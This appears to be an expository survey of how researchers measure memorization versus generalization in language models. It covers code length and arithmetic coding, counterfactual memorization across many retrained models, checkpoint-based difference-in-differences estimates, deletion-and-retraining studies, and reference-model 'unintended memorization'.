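# Telling memorized content from generalized competence in language models with compression and information measures

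## Storing a text, learning a rule, and measuring both in bits

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model on a large body of text, the training data, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Text they keep out of training is called held-out data. Generalization is success on cases outside the training data, while memorization means the model has kept something of a particular training text. Both produce correct answers, so they are hard to tell apart from the model's output alone.

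*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives two examples in which an exact output does not show that the model stored the text. In the first, a user asks for the value of 2^100, and the model correctly answers 1267650600228229401496703205376. It may have seen that number on a web page, or it may have calculated it. In the second, a user asks the model to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times, and it does. Some training document may contain the same repetitions, but the model did not need it to follow the instruction.

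The difference between memorized content and generalized competence matters when interpreting test scores, for example. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their equivalents in the training data, can raise a score without adding competence.

### What a correct answer can rest on

A correct answer can depend on a stored passage, a stored fact that no rule can produce, or a learned procedure. Reciting the Gettysburg Address requires a stored passage because the exact wording is the answer. Giving a stranger's birthday requires a stored fact, because the answer can be worded in different ways but the date can't be derived from anything else. Deciding whether 572 is less than 120523 requires only a procedure, which also works on numbers that no one has ever written down.

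The comparison of 572 with 120523 comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The paper proves that if a model's probabilities match real frequencies, its rate of false statements about arbitrary facts should be at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. No such bound holds for arithmetic. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Held-out questions are therefore a fair test of arithmetic but make no sense for birthdays.

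A model can also learn a fact from a passage without memorizing the passage. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events, trained models on them, then asked the models about the events. Since the events never happened, the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. The models often picked up facts without being able to recite the documents, and varied documents taught the facts better than terse lists did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that some of the gain may have come from general familiarity with the fictional material.

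Whether a model recalls an answer or derives it from a rule depends on the model, not the question. A model can memorize 7 × 8 = 56, as schoolchildren do, even though a rule also gives the answer.

Storing individual examples can also improve competence on new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the main theoretical argument. Real data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of case and very many rare ones. Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains a single picture of some odd species, and nothing in the other pictures reveals its name. Only a learner that keeps the label will recognize the next such bird. Some one-off pictures are flukes that will never recur, but one picture is not enough to tell a fluke from a rare species, so the best policy is to keep all the labels. In Feldman's example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the i-th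 most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then one-offs. Not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to a learner's error, when the best achievable error is about 15%.

There is some evidence from practice. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model. Feldman cites a comparison in which it cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, though only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. (Such training also adds noise, so forgetting rare examples need not account for the whole loss.)

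Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) studied generated text in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, training 18 open models on artificial languages with known grammars. When a model did best on held-out strings, it had usually already begun to memorize some training strings. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples helps a model handle new combinations of them.

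### Prediction as compression

Bits give stored passages, facts and procedures a common unit. If a model gives a token the probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a certain token costs nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, so the surprisals add up:

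code length = −log₂ P(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives each token in a ten-token text a probability of one half, the whole text has probability 1/1,024 and a code length of 10 bits. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would need about 156 bits for the same text. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 0.99 would need about 0.15 bits.

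The average surprisal over a body of text is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimize in training. (Software usually reports it with natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.) Training a language model therefore amounts to training a compressor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) stresses.

A method called arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to write this code as an actual file. Sender and receiver each hold a copy of the model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for every possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the string "AIXI". Their model gives A a probability of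 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, which leaves a piece 0.27 wide, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies the final interval, here the seven bits 0101010. The receiver runs the same model, finds which piece contains the number at each step, and so recovers the letters one by one.

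The width of the final interval equals the probability of the text, and specifying a point inside it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits. With exact arithmetic, the overhead is less than two bits for the whole message, however long it is.

Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. Chinchilla 70B, which was trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reached 30.3%. A small model trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but made the images more than twice as large. The large model must have been picking up regularities in the images and speech as it compressed them, because memorized English sentences would not help it predict pixels.

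These percentages leave out the size of the model itself. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but its parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes. Counting them as part of the compressed file raises the figure to 1,409%. Leaving them out means that a text stored in the parameters takes almost no bits to transmit.

A text can have a low code length either because the model has stored it or because the model has learned a rule that produces it. A person's birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, to encode with a model that has no information about the person, and close to zero bits with a model that has stored the date. The 31 digits of 2^100 take about 103 bits if the model treats them as random, but close to zero if it has stored them or can multiply.

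Held-out data offer a first way to separate the causes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) had models compress Wikipedia articles and BBC news from each month between 2017 and 2023. The first LLaMA model and its successor, Llama 2, compressed news up to early 2020 about equally well. LLaMA's compression then became sharply worse, around the point where its training data end. Llama 2's remained steady until September 2022, where its own training data end, and then worsened too. But these drops combine the lack of stored text with a change in subject matter, because even a model that had never stored any articles would predict reports of unfamiliar people and events less accurately.

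### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

Code length depends on the model that does the predicting. Entropy belongs to the source of the messages. It is the average surprisal under the true probabilities:

H(X) = Σ −p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a birthday has about 8.5 bits if all days are equally likely. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. A model's expected code length is therefore at least the entropy, and any excess comes from errors in the model's probabilities.

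Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. A person's birthday has about 8.5 bits of entropy, and about 4.9 bits remain once the month is known, so the month carries about 3.6 bits about the date. If X is the training data and Y is the trained model, their mutual information is a natural measure of how much the model holds about its data. But this total includes general knowledge of the language as well as anything the model has stored.

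Both quantities are averages over a source, but questions about memorization usually concern one particular text. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) shows how large the difference can be with the example of a source that only ever sends one of two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and intricate as a novel.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single text. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Similarly, a program of fewer than 20 characters can print the thousand cats, which take up about 4,000 characters. The digits of 2^100 look irregular, but "print(2**100)" produces them.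 Most strings have no such short program, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which is negligible for a long text but can dominate the result for a short one. Mutual information also has a counterpart for single texts, roughly K(x) − K(x | y), which is how much shorter the program that prints x can be when it has access to y.

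No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

Upper estimates are easy to get, since any compressed version of a text is a valid description of it. A language model's code length is such an estimate, provided that the total includes the decoding program and the model, or the receiver already has them. Morris and colleagues use model likelihoods in this way. The estimate can be far too high, and there is no general way to tell by how much. A model that cannot predict the digits of π needs about 3.3 bits to encode each one, although a short program can generate them all. The same problem can arise when researchers use a second model, called a reference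 model, to estimate how well a text could be predicted without having been stored. If the reference model cannot multiply, the digits of 2^100 will look as if the first model has stored them.

### Word-for-word output as evidence

The most common test for memorization, verbatim reproduction, gives the model the opening words of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word. Passing does not by itself show that the model stored that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

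Competence does not explain all of the 40%. For every passage they sampled, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the data that the deletion had missed, so in many cases the model had stored another copy. After a much stricter filter removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could still complete about 1% of the passages. These tended to be patterns that a model can continue by rule, such as counting in Roman numerals. All of these models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

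Memorization does not require verbatim reproduction either. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, imagine a model trained on a sentence that gives John Smith's phone number. If the model later produces a new sentence about calling John Smith that includes the correct number, a string comparison will not flag the sentence, even though it reveals his number.

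Program code makes this measurable. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening lines of functions from their training data, then ran each original function and the model's version on the same inputs. They counted a function as memorized if the model's version behaved the same but shared little text with the original, and a reference model without that training failed to match the behaviour. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and the dataset.

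Their figures for near-verbatim output show why the reference model is needed. On one set of Python functions, the model trained on the set came close to the original text in 1.6% of cases. An earlier version, from before that training, did so in 1.2%. The 1.6% alone would suggest about four times as much memorization from that training as the 0.4-point difference does. The difference is still an imperfect measure, because the earlier version may have seen nearly identical code elsewhere, and the later one had more training of every kind.

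### Compared with what?

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a German speaker and an English speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart and recite it perfectly. The English speaker has memorized more, because the German speaker could have guessed much of the paragraph from knowing the language. The recitals are identical, so the amount memorized depends on how much of the paragraph each speaker could have produced without studying it.

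The choice of baseline can reverse the order in which strings count as memorized. Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare, in a single training set-up with Mistral-7B. By one measure, a string is memorized once the model's loss on it drops below a fixed threshold. The common string reached that threshold first, at the sixth pass through the data, and the other two reached it at the tenth and twelfth. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string in question, the order reversed and the rare string came first. A common string shares most of its grammar with other strings, so a model that has never seen it still predicts it well, and training on the string itself takes longer to make a difference.

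Every measure of memorization therefore needs a point of comparison, and the measures use different ones. Counterfactual memorization compares the model with one trained without the example. Unintended memorization uses the number of bits that a reference model needs to encode the text. The adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it. Excess description length is the number of bits needed to encode data in sequence while a model learns from them, minus the number the finished model would need for the same number of unseen items. For a contaminated benchmark, the comparison is with the score that the same model would have reached without the exposure.

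## Training with and without an example

To find out whether a model's performance on a text depends on having seen that text, researchers can train the model again without it. If the new model does about as well, the rest of the training data was enough. If it does much worse, the text itself made the difference. Counterfactual memorization is the average size of that difference. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it as follows:

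mem(x) = mean of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x − mean of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that do not

Here A is the training procedure, S is a random subset of the available data, A(S) is the resulting model, and M measures how well that model does on x. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M, the share of tokens in x that the model ranks first given the tokens before them. M can also be code length, with the subtraction reversed. If encoding x takes an average of 90 bits with models trained without x and 20 bits with models trained on it, training on x saves 70 bits.

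### Two groups of models

Retraining a single model without a text gives a poor estimate of that text's effect. Training normally starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so two models trained on the same data differ a little, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one text. Testing every text this way would also take a separate training run for each.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained many models, each on its own random subset of the data. For any text, some of the models have seen it and the others have not. The estimate is the mean performance of the models that saw the text minus the mean performance of those that did not. The same models can be used for every text by regrouping them according to which ones saw it.

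Suppose there are eight models, each trained on a random half of a collection. The table gives invented accuracies for three texts.

| Text | Four models that saw it | Four models that did not | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice printed in thousands of books | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Minutes of one village meeting | 0.84, 0.80, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.52 |
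| One line of random characters | 0.06, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.01 |

All eight models can recite the copyright notice almost perfectly, so a test of verbatim reproduction would flag it. Its counterfactual score is close to zero because the models could learn it just as well from the other books. Only the minutes score high, because their content appears in no other document. The random characters also score close to zero, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Since a low score can mean that every model predicts the text well or that none does, interpreting it requires the two means as well as their difference.

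### What 400 models found

Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents each from RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. To check that 400 models were enough, they compared document rankings from separate, smaller groups of models. Rankings from groups of six disagreed, but agreement began to level off near its maximum at 96 models per group.

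The highest scores went to texts in odd formats. A news item in all capitals scored 0.65, and a mixed English and Arabic text and a recipe for pork soup each scored about 0.58. Ordinary reports of particular events scored lower, such as one about a Texas student's suspension from school, at 0.28. Articles that a website had produced from a template, changing only the company name and the prices, scored about 0.04. High-scoring texts contain material that a model cannot learn from the rest of the collection, but that material need not be private or important. Many of the hardest texts, such as badly formatted ones, scored low for the same reason as the random characters in the table.

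Each text is training data for the models that saw it and unseen data for the others, so counterfactual memorization averaged over a whole dataset equals the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. Feldman proved this for labels, using a version of the definition that removes one example at a time. On RealNews, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in training documents and 31.1% in validation documents, so the average score should be about 0.165. The individual scores are consistent with this average. About 85% of the articles never scored above 0.2 during training, but 99.5% scored above 0.1 at some point, which means the models memorized a little of almost every article.

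The set-up partly caused this much memorization. Each model trained on its documents 60 times, and validation accuracy began to fall after about five passes. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes.

The same 400 models can also measure how training on one text affects another. Counterfactual influence uses the same subtraction, but measures performance on a different text, x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = mean of M on x′ for models that saw x − mean of M on x′ for models that did not

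A held-out news report about a book by the former pope Benedict XVI had a near-duplicate in the training data. Training on the near-duplicate raised accuracy on the held-out report by 0.12. For most held-out articles, any single training article had almost no effect on accuracy, as one would expect if the models predicted them from patterns that many articles share. Comparing models trained with and without particular benchmark questions similarly shows how much exposure raises a score.

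### How near-duplicates lower the score

About 38,000 of the RealNews articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, the correlation between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Removing one copy changes little when others remain. In this set-up, a model trained without an article that had four near-duplicates still had a 68% chance of being trained on at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁴).

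Zhang and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they aimed to filter out common text, but it is a serious weakness for other purposes. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested it with 1,000 question-and-answer records that appeared once and 100 records that appeared in five versions. These were the original and four copies, each with a single token of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the records.

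Counterfactual memorization, measured here as the drop in loss, averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for the records with near-duplicates. But when the researchers gave the models only the questions, the models' answers were much closer to the originals for the duplicated records. Those answers averaged 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.07 for the unique records. Counterfactual memorization therefore ranked the records that the models reproduced more closely as less memorized. A model that had missed one version of a duplicated record had a 94% chance of having seen at least one of the other four.

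A low score therefore means that one copy made little difference, and the model may still have stored the text from the other copies. Meeus and colleagues propose measuring every training record's influence on the text. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that the images with the lowest ratios had visible near-copies in the data.

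### When accuracy requires single examples

A high counterfactual score shows that the model got information from a particular training example, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is for other inputs. In Feldman's bird example, the label on the only photograph of a rare species would have a high score, and the learner uses that same label to name the next bird of that species.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to keep such labels:

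expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

A one-off is the only example of its kind in the training data. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among n samples. In Feldman's numerical case, with 50,000 samples and a long-tailed distribution, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so a kind seen once should account for roughly one in 106,000 future cases. However, about 17% of the samples are one-offs. If a learner guesses their labels among ten equally common classes, it gets about nine in ten wrong, and the resulting loss is 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about the 7 percentage points that Feldman reports.

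The rarest kinds in this distribution have a frequency of only about 0.09/n, so storing their labels helps very little. The learner has to store them anyway because it cannot distinguish these kinds from those with a frequency near 1/n, whose labels are worth storing.

The argument holds only under several conditions. The rare kinds must together make up a sizeable part of the data; *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives 5% to 10% as an example. The label must be hard to predict from the rest of the data. What the learner stores must also apply to other members of the same kind, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Storing the exact pixels of one bird photograph would not help with the next photograph. Most labels must also be right. If a mislabelled example resembles many correctly labelled ones, the others already reveal the true label, and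 fitting the error can do harm.

Some information never becomes useful for new cases, but a model still needs it. English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule but have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a mathematical model of a learner that needs both. Each training input is a list of d random numbers, x. With probability 1 − ε its label follows a hidden rule,

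y = sign(w* · x / √d),

where w* is a fixed list of weights that the learner never sees. With probability ε the label is a fact, a plus or minus chosen by coin toss. The learner is not told which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues then measure two error rates: how often the trained learner gets the facts wrong when it sees those inputs again, and how often it misapplies the rule to new inputs.

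With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, about 100 labels are facts, and about 50 of those match the rule by chance. A learner that knows the rule exactly but has stored no labels gets about half the facts wrong. A learner that has stored all 1,000 labels without learning any rule gets every fact right but can only guess on new inputs.

During training, the facts are indistinguishable from errors in the labels. A learner tested only on new inputs would do best to ignore them as far as possible. Requiring it to recall them as well changes which learners do well. Farné and colleagues found that a learner with enough spare parameters can fit the facts and still recover the rule. How well it does both depends on its design and on regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on new inputs can be strong enough to erase some of the facts. In an experiment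 with images, this conflict remained for methods that compare inputs in a fixed way, but deeper networks that learned their own representations recalled the facts and generalized better. These experiments show that one network can do both, but their labels are far simpler than language, and they don't measure how a language model divides its parameters between the two.

In this model, counterfactual memorization also fails to detect stored facts that agree with the rule by chance. Suppose a learner knows the rule perfectly and has stored every fact. A fact that contradicts the rule scores 1, because the learner would get it wrong without having seen it. A fact that agrees with the rule by chance scores 0 even though the learner has stored it too, because the rule alone gives the same answer.

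### Cheaper estimates

Training a large language model 400 times to measure memorization is infeasible. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use only two models. They split a dataset at random into two halves, train one model on each, and compare the log-probabilities the two models give to the same text. Anything both models learn raises both probabilities and cancels out in the comparison.

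Averaged over all possible splits and training runs, this comparison equals counterfactual memorization for models trained on half the data, so the estimate is unbiased, but it is noisy. In the table above, comparing one model that saw the village minutes with one that did not gives between 0.46 and 0.58, which is high either way. For the copyright notice, the result ranges from −0.01 to 0.03, which is too imprecise to rank it among other common texts. A single pair of models can be used to estimate an average over many texts or to identify a text with a very large effect.

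Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether models store answers that they could have derived. They fine-tuned small models (trained them further) on invented job applications, each with a portal number. At the easiest of five levels, the number followed from the job role and the minute of submission. At the hardest, it was a weighted sum of six details that wrapped around at 10,000. The applications never stated the rule, and their text was identical at every level except for the number. The researchers then gave the models only an applicant's name and ID and asked for the number, so the models could answer only from memory.

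At the easiest level, the models learned the rule within a few passes and had memorized almost none of the numbers when they did best on validation data. At the levels where they could not find the rule, they associated the numbers with the names instead. Since only the difficulty of the rule changed, this is good evidence that models store some answers because they failed to learn how to produce them.

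Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, compared models trained with and without a single text, which they added to one training step. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in eight groups of four. The models in each group were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one model trained on a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real person, another on a similar passage about an invented person, and a third on random characters. The fourth continued with its normal data.

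Fifty steps later, the models trained on a given biography predicted it better than those trained on the other, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The difference is about 11 or 12 bits over the whole passage. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. For the invented person, this is reasonable evidence of forgetting, because the test could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats. For the real person, it could only have detected an effect of 0.079, which is larger than the original effect, so the original effect may not have shrunk at all.

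Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining altogether by using the checkpoints that developers save during a single run. A model improves on all text as training proceeds, so a later checkpoint will predict a given batch of training texts better even if the model has stored none of it. To remove this general improvement, they subtract the improvement on held-out texts over the same period:

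memorization = (Y_c(batch) − Y_before(batch)) − (Y_c(held-out) − Y_before(held-out))

Y is the average log-probability of the texts, "before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch, and c is a later checkpoint. Suppose the texts in the batch take an average of 5,000 bits each before training and 4,880 at checkpoint c, while held-out texts go from 5,040 to 4,950. The batch improved by 120 bits per text and the held-out texts by 90, so memorization accounts for the other 30 bits per text.

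Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it rests on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the model would have improved by the same 90 bits on the batch without training on it. Random shuffling makes this plausible, but the assumption would fail if, for example, the batch contained more program code than the held-out texts at a time when the model was improving quickly at code. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a batch doesn't affect earlier checkpoints. Lesci and colleagues also used models trained on deduplicated data, to reduce the risk that copies elsewhere in the data would distort the result.

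They applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the checkpoints and the order of the data. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one. Training on a batch produced some memorization at first, and more when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was high. Much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when the models remembered the most recent batches best. Larger models kept more, and the smallest kept nothing measurable. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saw similar forgetting in OLMo-2-1B, a newer open model. The model's advantage on a new batch peaked about 25 steps after it saw the batch, then shrank until the model did no better than one that had never seen it. Speck and Shepard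 added their passages in the first 3% of training, so these results would predict some forgetting there.

The method of Lesci and colleagues describes one actual model rather than an average over many training runs. But it averages over texts, so it cannot measure how much the model has memorized any individual text. If a model has memorized one text in a thousand by 500 bits and the others not at all, the average is half a bit per text. Other methods, such as the one in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), test only the finished model and make no comparison during training.

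### A stricter comparison

Counterfactual memorization compares a model trained on a text with one that has had the same amount of training without it. If training goes on too long, the comparison model starts to overfit its own data, and its predictions for the missing text get worse. The difference between the two models' predictions then grows even if the first model has learned nothing more about the text.

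Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem with contextual memorization. They record the loss on a text s after every pass for a model trained without it, and use the lowest value as the threshold:

contextual score = (lowest loss without s − current loss with s) / lowest loss without s

Suppose the loss on s of a model trained without s falls to 0.9 after five passes, then rises to 1.3 by the twelfth. At that point, the model trained with s has a loss of 0.6. The contextual score is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or 0.33. Ghosh and colleagues scale counterfactual memorization in the same way, which gives (1.3 − 0.6)/1.3, or 0.54. The difference of 0.21 comes entirely from the rise in loss of the model trained without s.

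The lowest loss cannot exceed the current loss, so the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score, and contextual memorization never begins earlier. After counterfactual memorization begins but before contextual memorization does, a model predicts a string better for having trained on it, but no better than it eventually could have by training only on the other strings. The contextual score has the stricter threshold, which suits the question of whether a model needed the text. The counterfactual score is more relevant to privacy, where the question is whether someone could tell that the text was in the training data.

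Zhang and colleagues' scores are probably too high by this standard, because their models trained for 60 passes and began to overfit after five.

Measuring contextual memorization still requires training a new model for every string. To avoid this, Ghosh and colleagues use a held-out string that is equally common in the language as a stand-in for the missing one. This works in their artificial languages, where strings of equal frequency were about equally hard to learn. A stand-in is much harder to find in ordinary text. An equally rare news report may involve different people and events, and may be easier or harder for a model for reasons unrelated to memorization.

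### Deleting what a model can recite

Liu and colleagues used deletion and retraining to study verbatim reproduction. They first trained each of their models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. To find the passages to delete, they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed about 77,000 of these passages and the largest about 176,000.

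The models retrained without exact copies of the passages still completed up to 40% of them. If a completion counts as 1 and a failure as 0, these passages have a counterfactual score of 0 in this pair of models, although the original model recited them perfectly. The near-duplicates the researchers found for a sample of these passages differed from them by fewer than 20 single-character edits.

Liu and colleagues also tried two filters between exact deletion and the five-token filter, deleting any 50-token stretch of training text that shared 20 or 10 consecutive tokens with a passage. As the filter tightened, famous quotations dropped out and simple patterns made up more of the remaining passages. To check this shift, the researchers tested whether GPT-2 XL and a model trained on entirely separate data could complete the same passages, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, another language model, to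 identify passages that continued a pattern. The share of patterns rose by all three tests. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the 1% of passages that survived the strictest filter would be about 1,500 passages. The researchers found no completion that went beyond continuing a recognizable pattern or piecing a text together from close relatives.

Five-token phrases such as "at the end of the" are common, so the strict filter also removes a lot of unrelated text when it deletes every stretch that contains one. If the new model then fails to complete a passage, the reason may be that the filter removed other examples that would have let the model predict the passage without storing it.

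Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-copy version when they retrained OLMo-2-1B (about 1.5 billion parameters) on 210 billion tokens. They used a checkpoint of the original model to find passages it could complete, sampled 1,000, and replaced every training sequence containing one. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages (in their appendix, they report only "above 60%").

The figure is probably high in large part because many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate. One came from a genealogy website that invites visitors to look for relatives with a particular surname and then describes the US census. The surname is in the opening that the researchers gave the model, and the part it had to complete is the same for every surname. Deleting the page for one surname from the training data leaves the pages for others, and a model that has stored the template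 from those can finish the deleted page word for word.

The new model might have failed to complete some of the passages even if they had not been deleted. The original model also completed fewer of them at its other checkpoints than at the one used to choose them. Bordt and Pawelczyk also ran nine other experiments in the same training run. Their usual test for interference between experiments did not suit this one, so they searched the other experiments' data to make sure that none of it reintroduced the deleted passages.

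### What counts as removing an example

For the genealogy page, the result depends on what the researchers delete from the training data. If they delete only that page, the new model can still complete it, so the page looks unmemorized. If they deleted every page that uses the template, the new model would presumably fail, and the template would look memorized. Both conclusions would be correct, because the original model stored the template but did not need any particular page to do so.

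Deleting exact copies of a text often leaves many near-copies in the training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) searched for near-matches to repeated sequences in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. Of the sequences that occurred 32 times word for word, at least 10% had more than 32 further near-matches. The figure is a minimum because the search only covered sequences that were themselves repeated. Searching for shared runs of tokens can also miss relevant texts, since Liu and colleagues trained a model to recite a text using altered versions that shared no long run with the original.

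Deleting too much can make a general skill look like memorization. A model that can multiply may produce the digits of 2^100 without having seen the page that lists them. If researchers also deleted every example of multiplication, the model would probably fail, but this would show only that multiplication has to be learned from examples. To test for memorization, researchers should delete every copy and rewording of the particular content but keep the material that teaches the general rule. The line between the two is fairly clear for arithmetic but not for a licence or a news story, because the other versions contain both the wording and the pattern.

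Rewordings remain the least explored case. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained, one document strongly influenced another mainly when the two shared a lot of text. They suspected that in more capable models, documents that share only their meaning would also influence each other, and suggested testing this with old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article.

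## Counting the bits a model holds about a text

Retraining without a text shows what one copy of it contributed, but most researchers only have a finished model. Unintended memorization is a measure for that situation. It is the number of bits the model saves in encoding a text beyond what a second model, the reference model, already saves. Morris and colleagues proposed the measure and used it to estimate capacity, the largest number of bits about its training data that a model can hold. They presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, under the title *How much can language models memorize?*

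### From mutual information to a ratio of probabilities

To remove general knowledge of the language from the mutual information between the training data X and the trained model M, Morris and colleagues condition on G, the process that generated the data:

unintended memorization = I(X; M | G) = H(X | G) − H(X | G, M)

H(X | G) is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who knows the process completely. That person knows English grammar and the rules of arithmetic, but not which sentences the developers collected. Anything more they can learn from the model is specific to this dataset. Morris and colleagues call the rest of the mutual information generalization, so they measure generalization in bits rather than by the rate of success on new cases.

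For a single text x, Morris and colleagues replace the entropies with Kolmogorov complexity, which they estimate with code lengths. The reference model stands in for G. With the reference model alone, x takes −log₂ p_reference(x) bits. Someone who has both models can use whichever gives the shorter code. The saving is therefore

−log₂ p_reference(x) − min(−log₂ p_reference(x), −log₂ p_target(x))

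= −log₂ p_reference(x) + log₂ max(p_reference(x), p_target(x))

= max(0, log₂(p_target(x) / p_reference(x)))

where the target is the model under study. If a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 120 with the target, the unintended memorization is 80 bits, which means that the target gives the text a probability 2⁸⁰ times as high. If the numbers are the other way round, the result is zero and not −80, because someone with both models would simply ignore the target.

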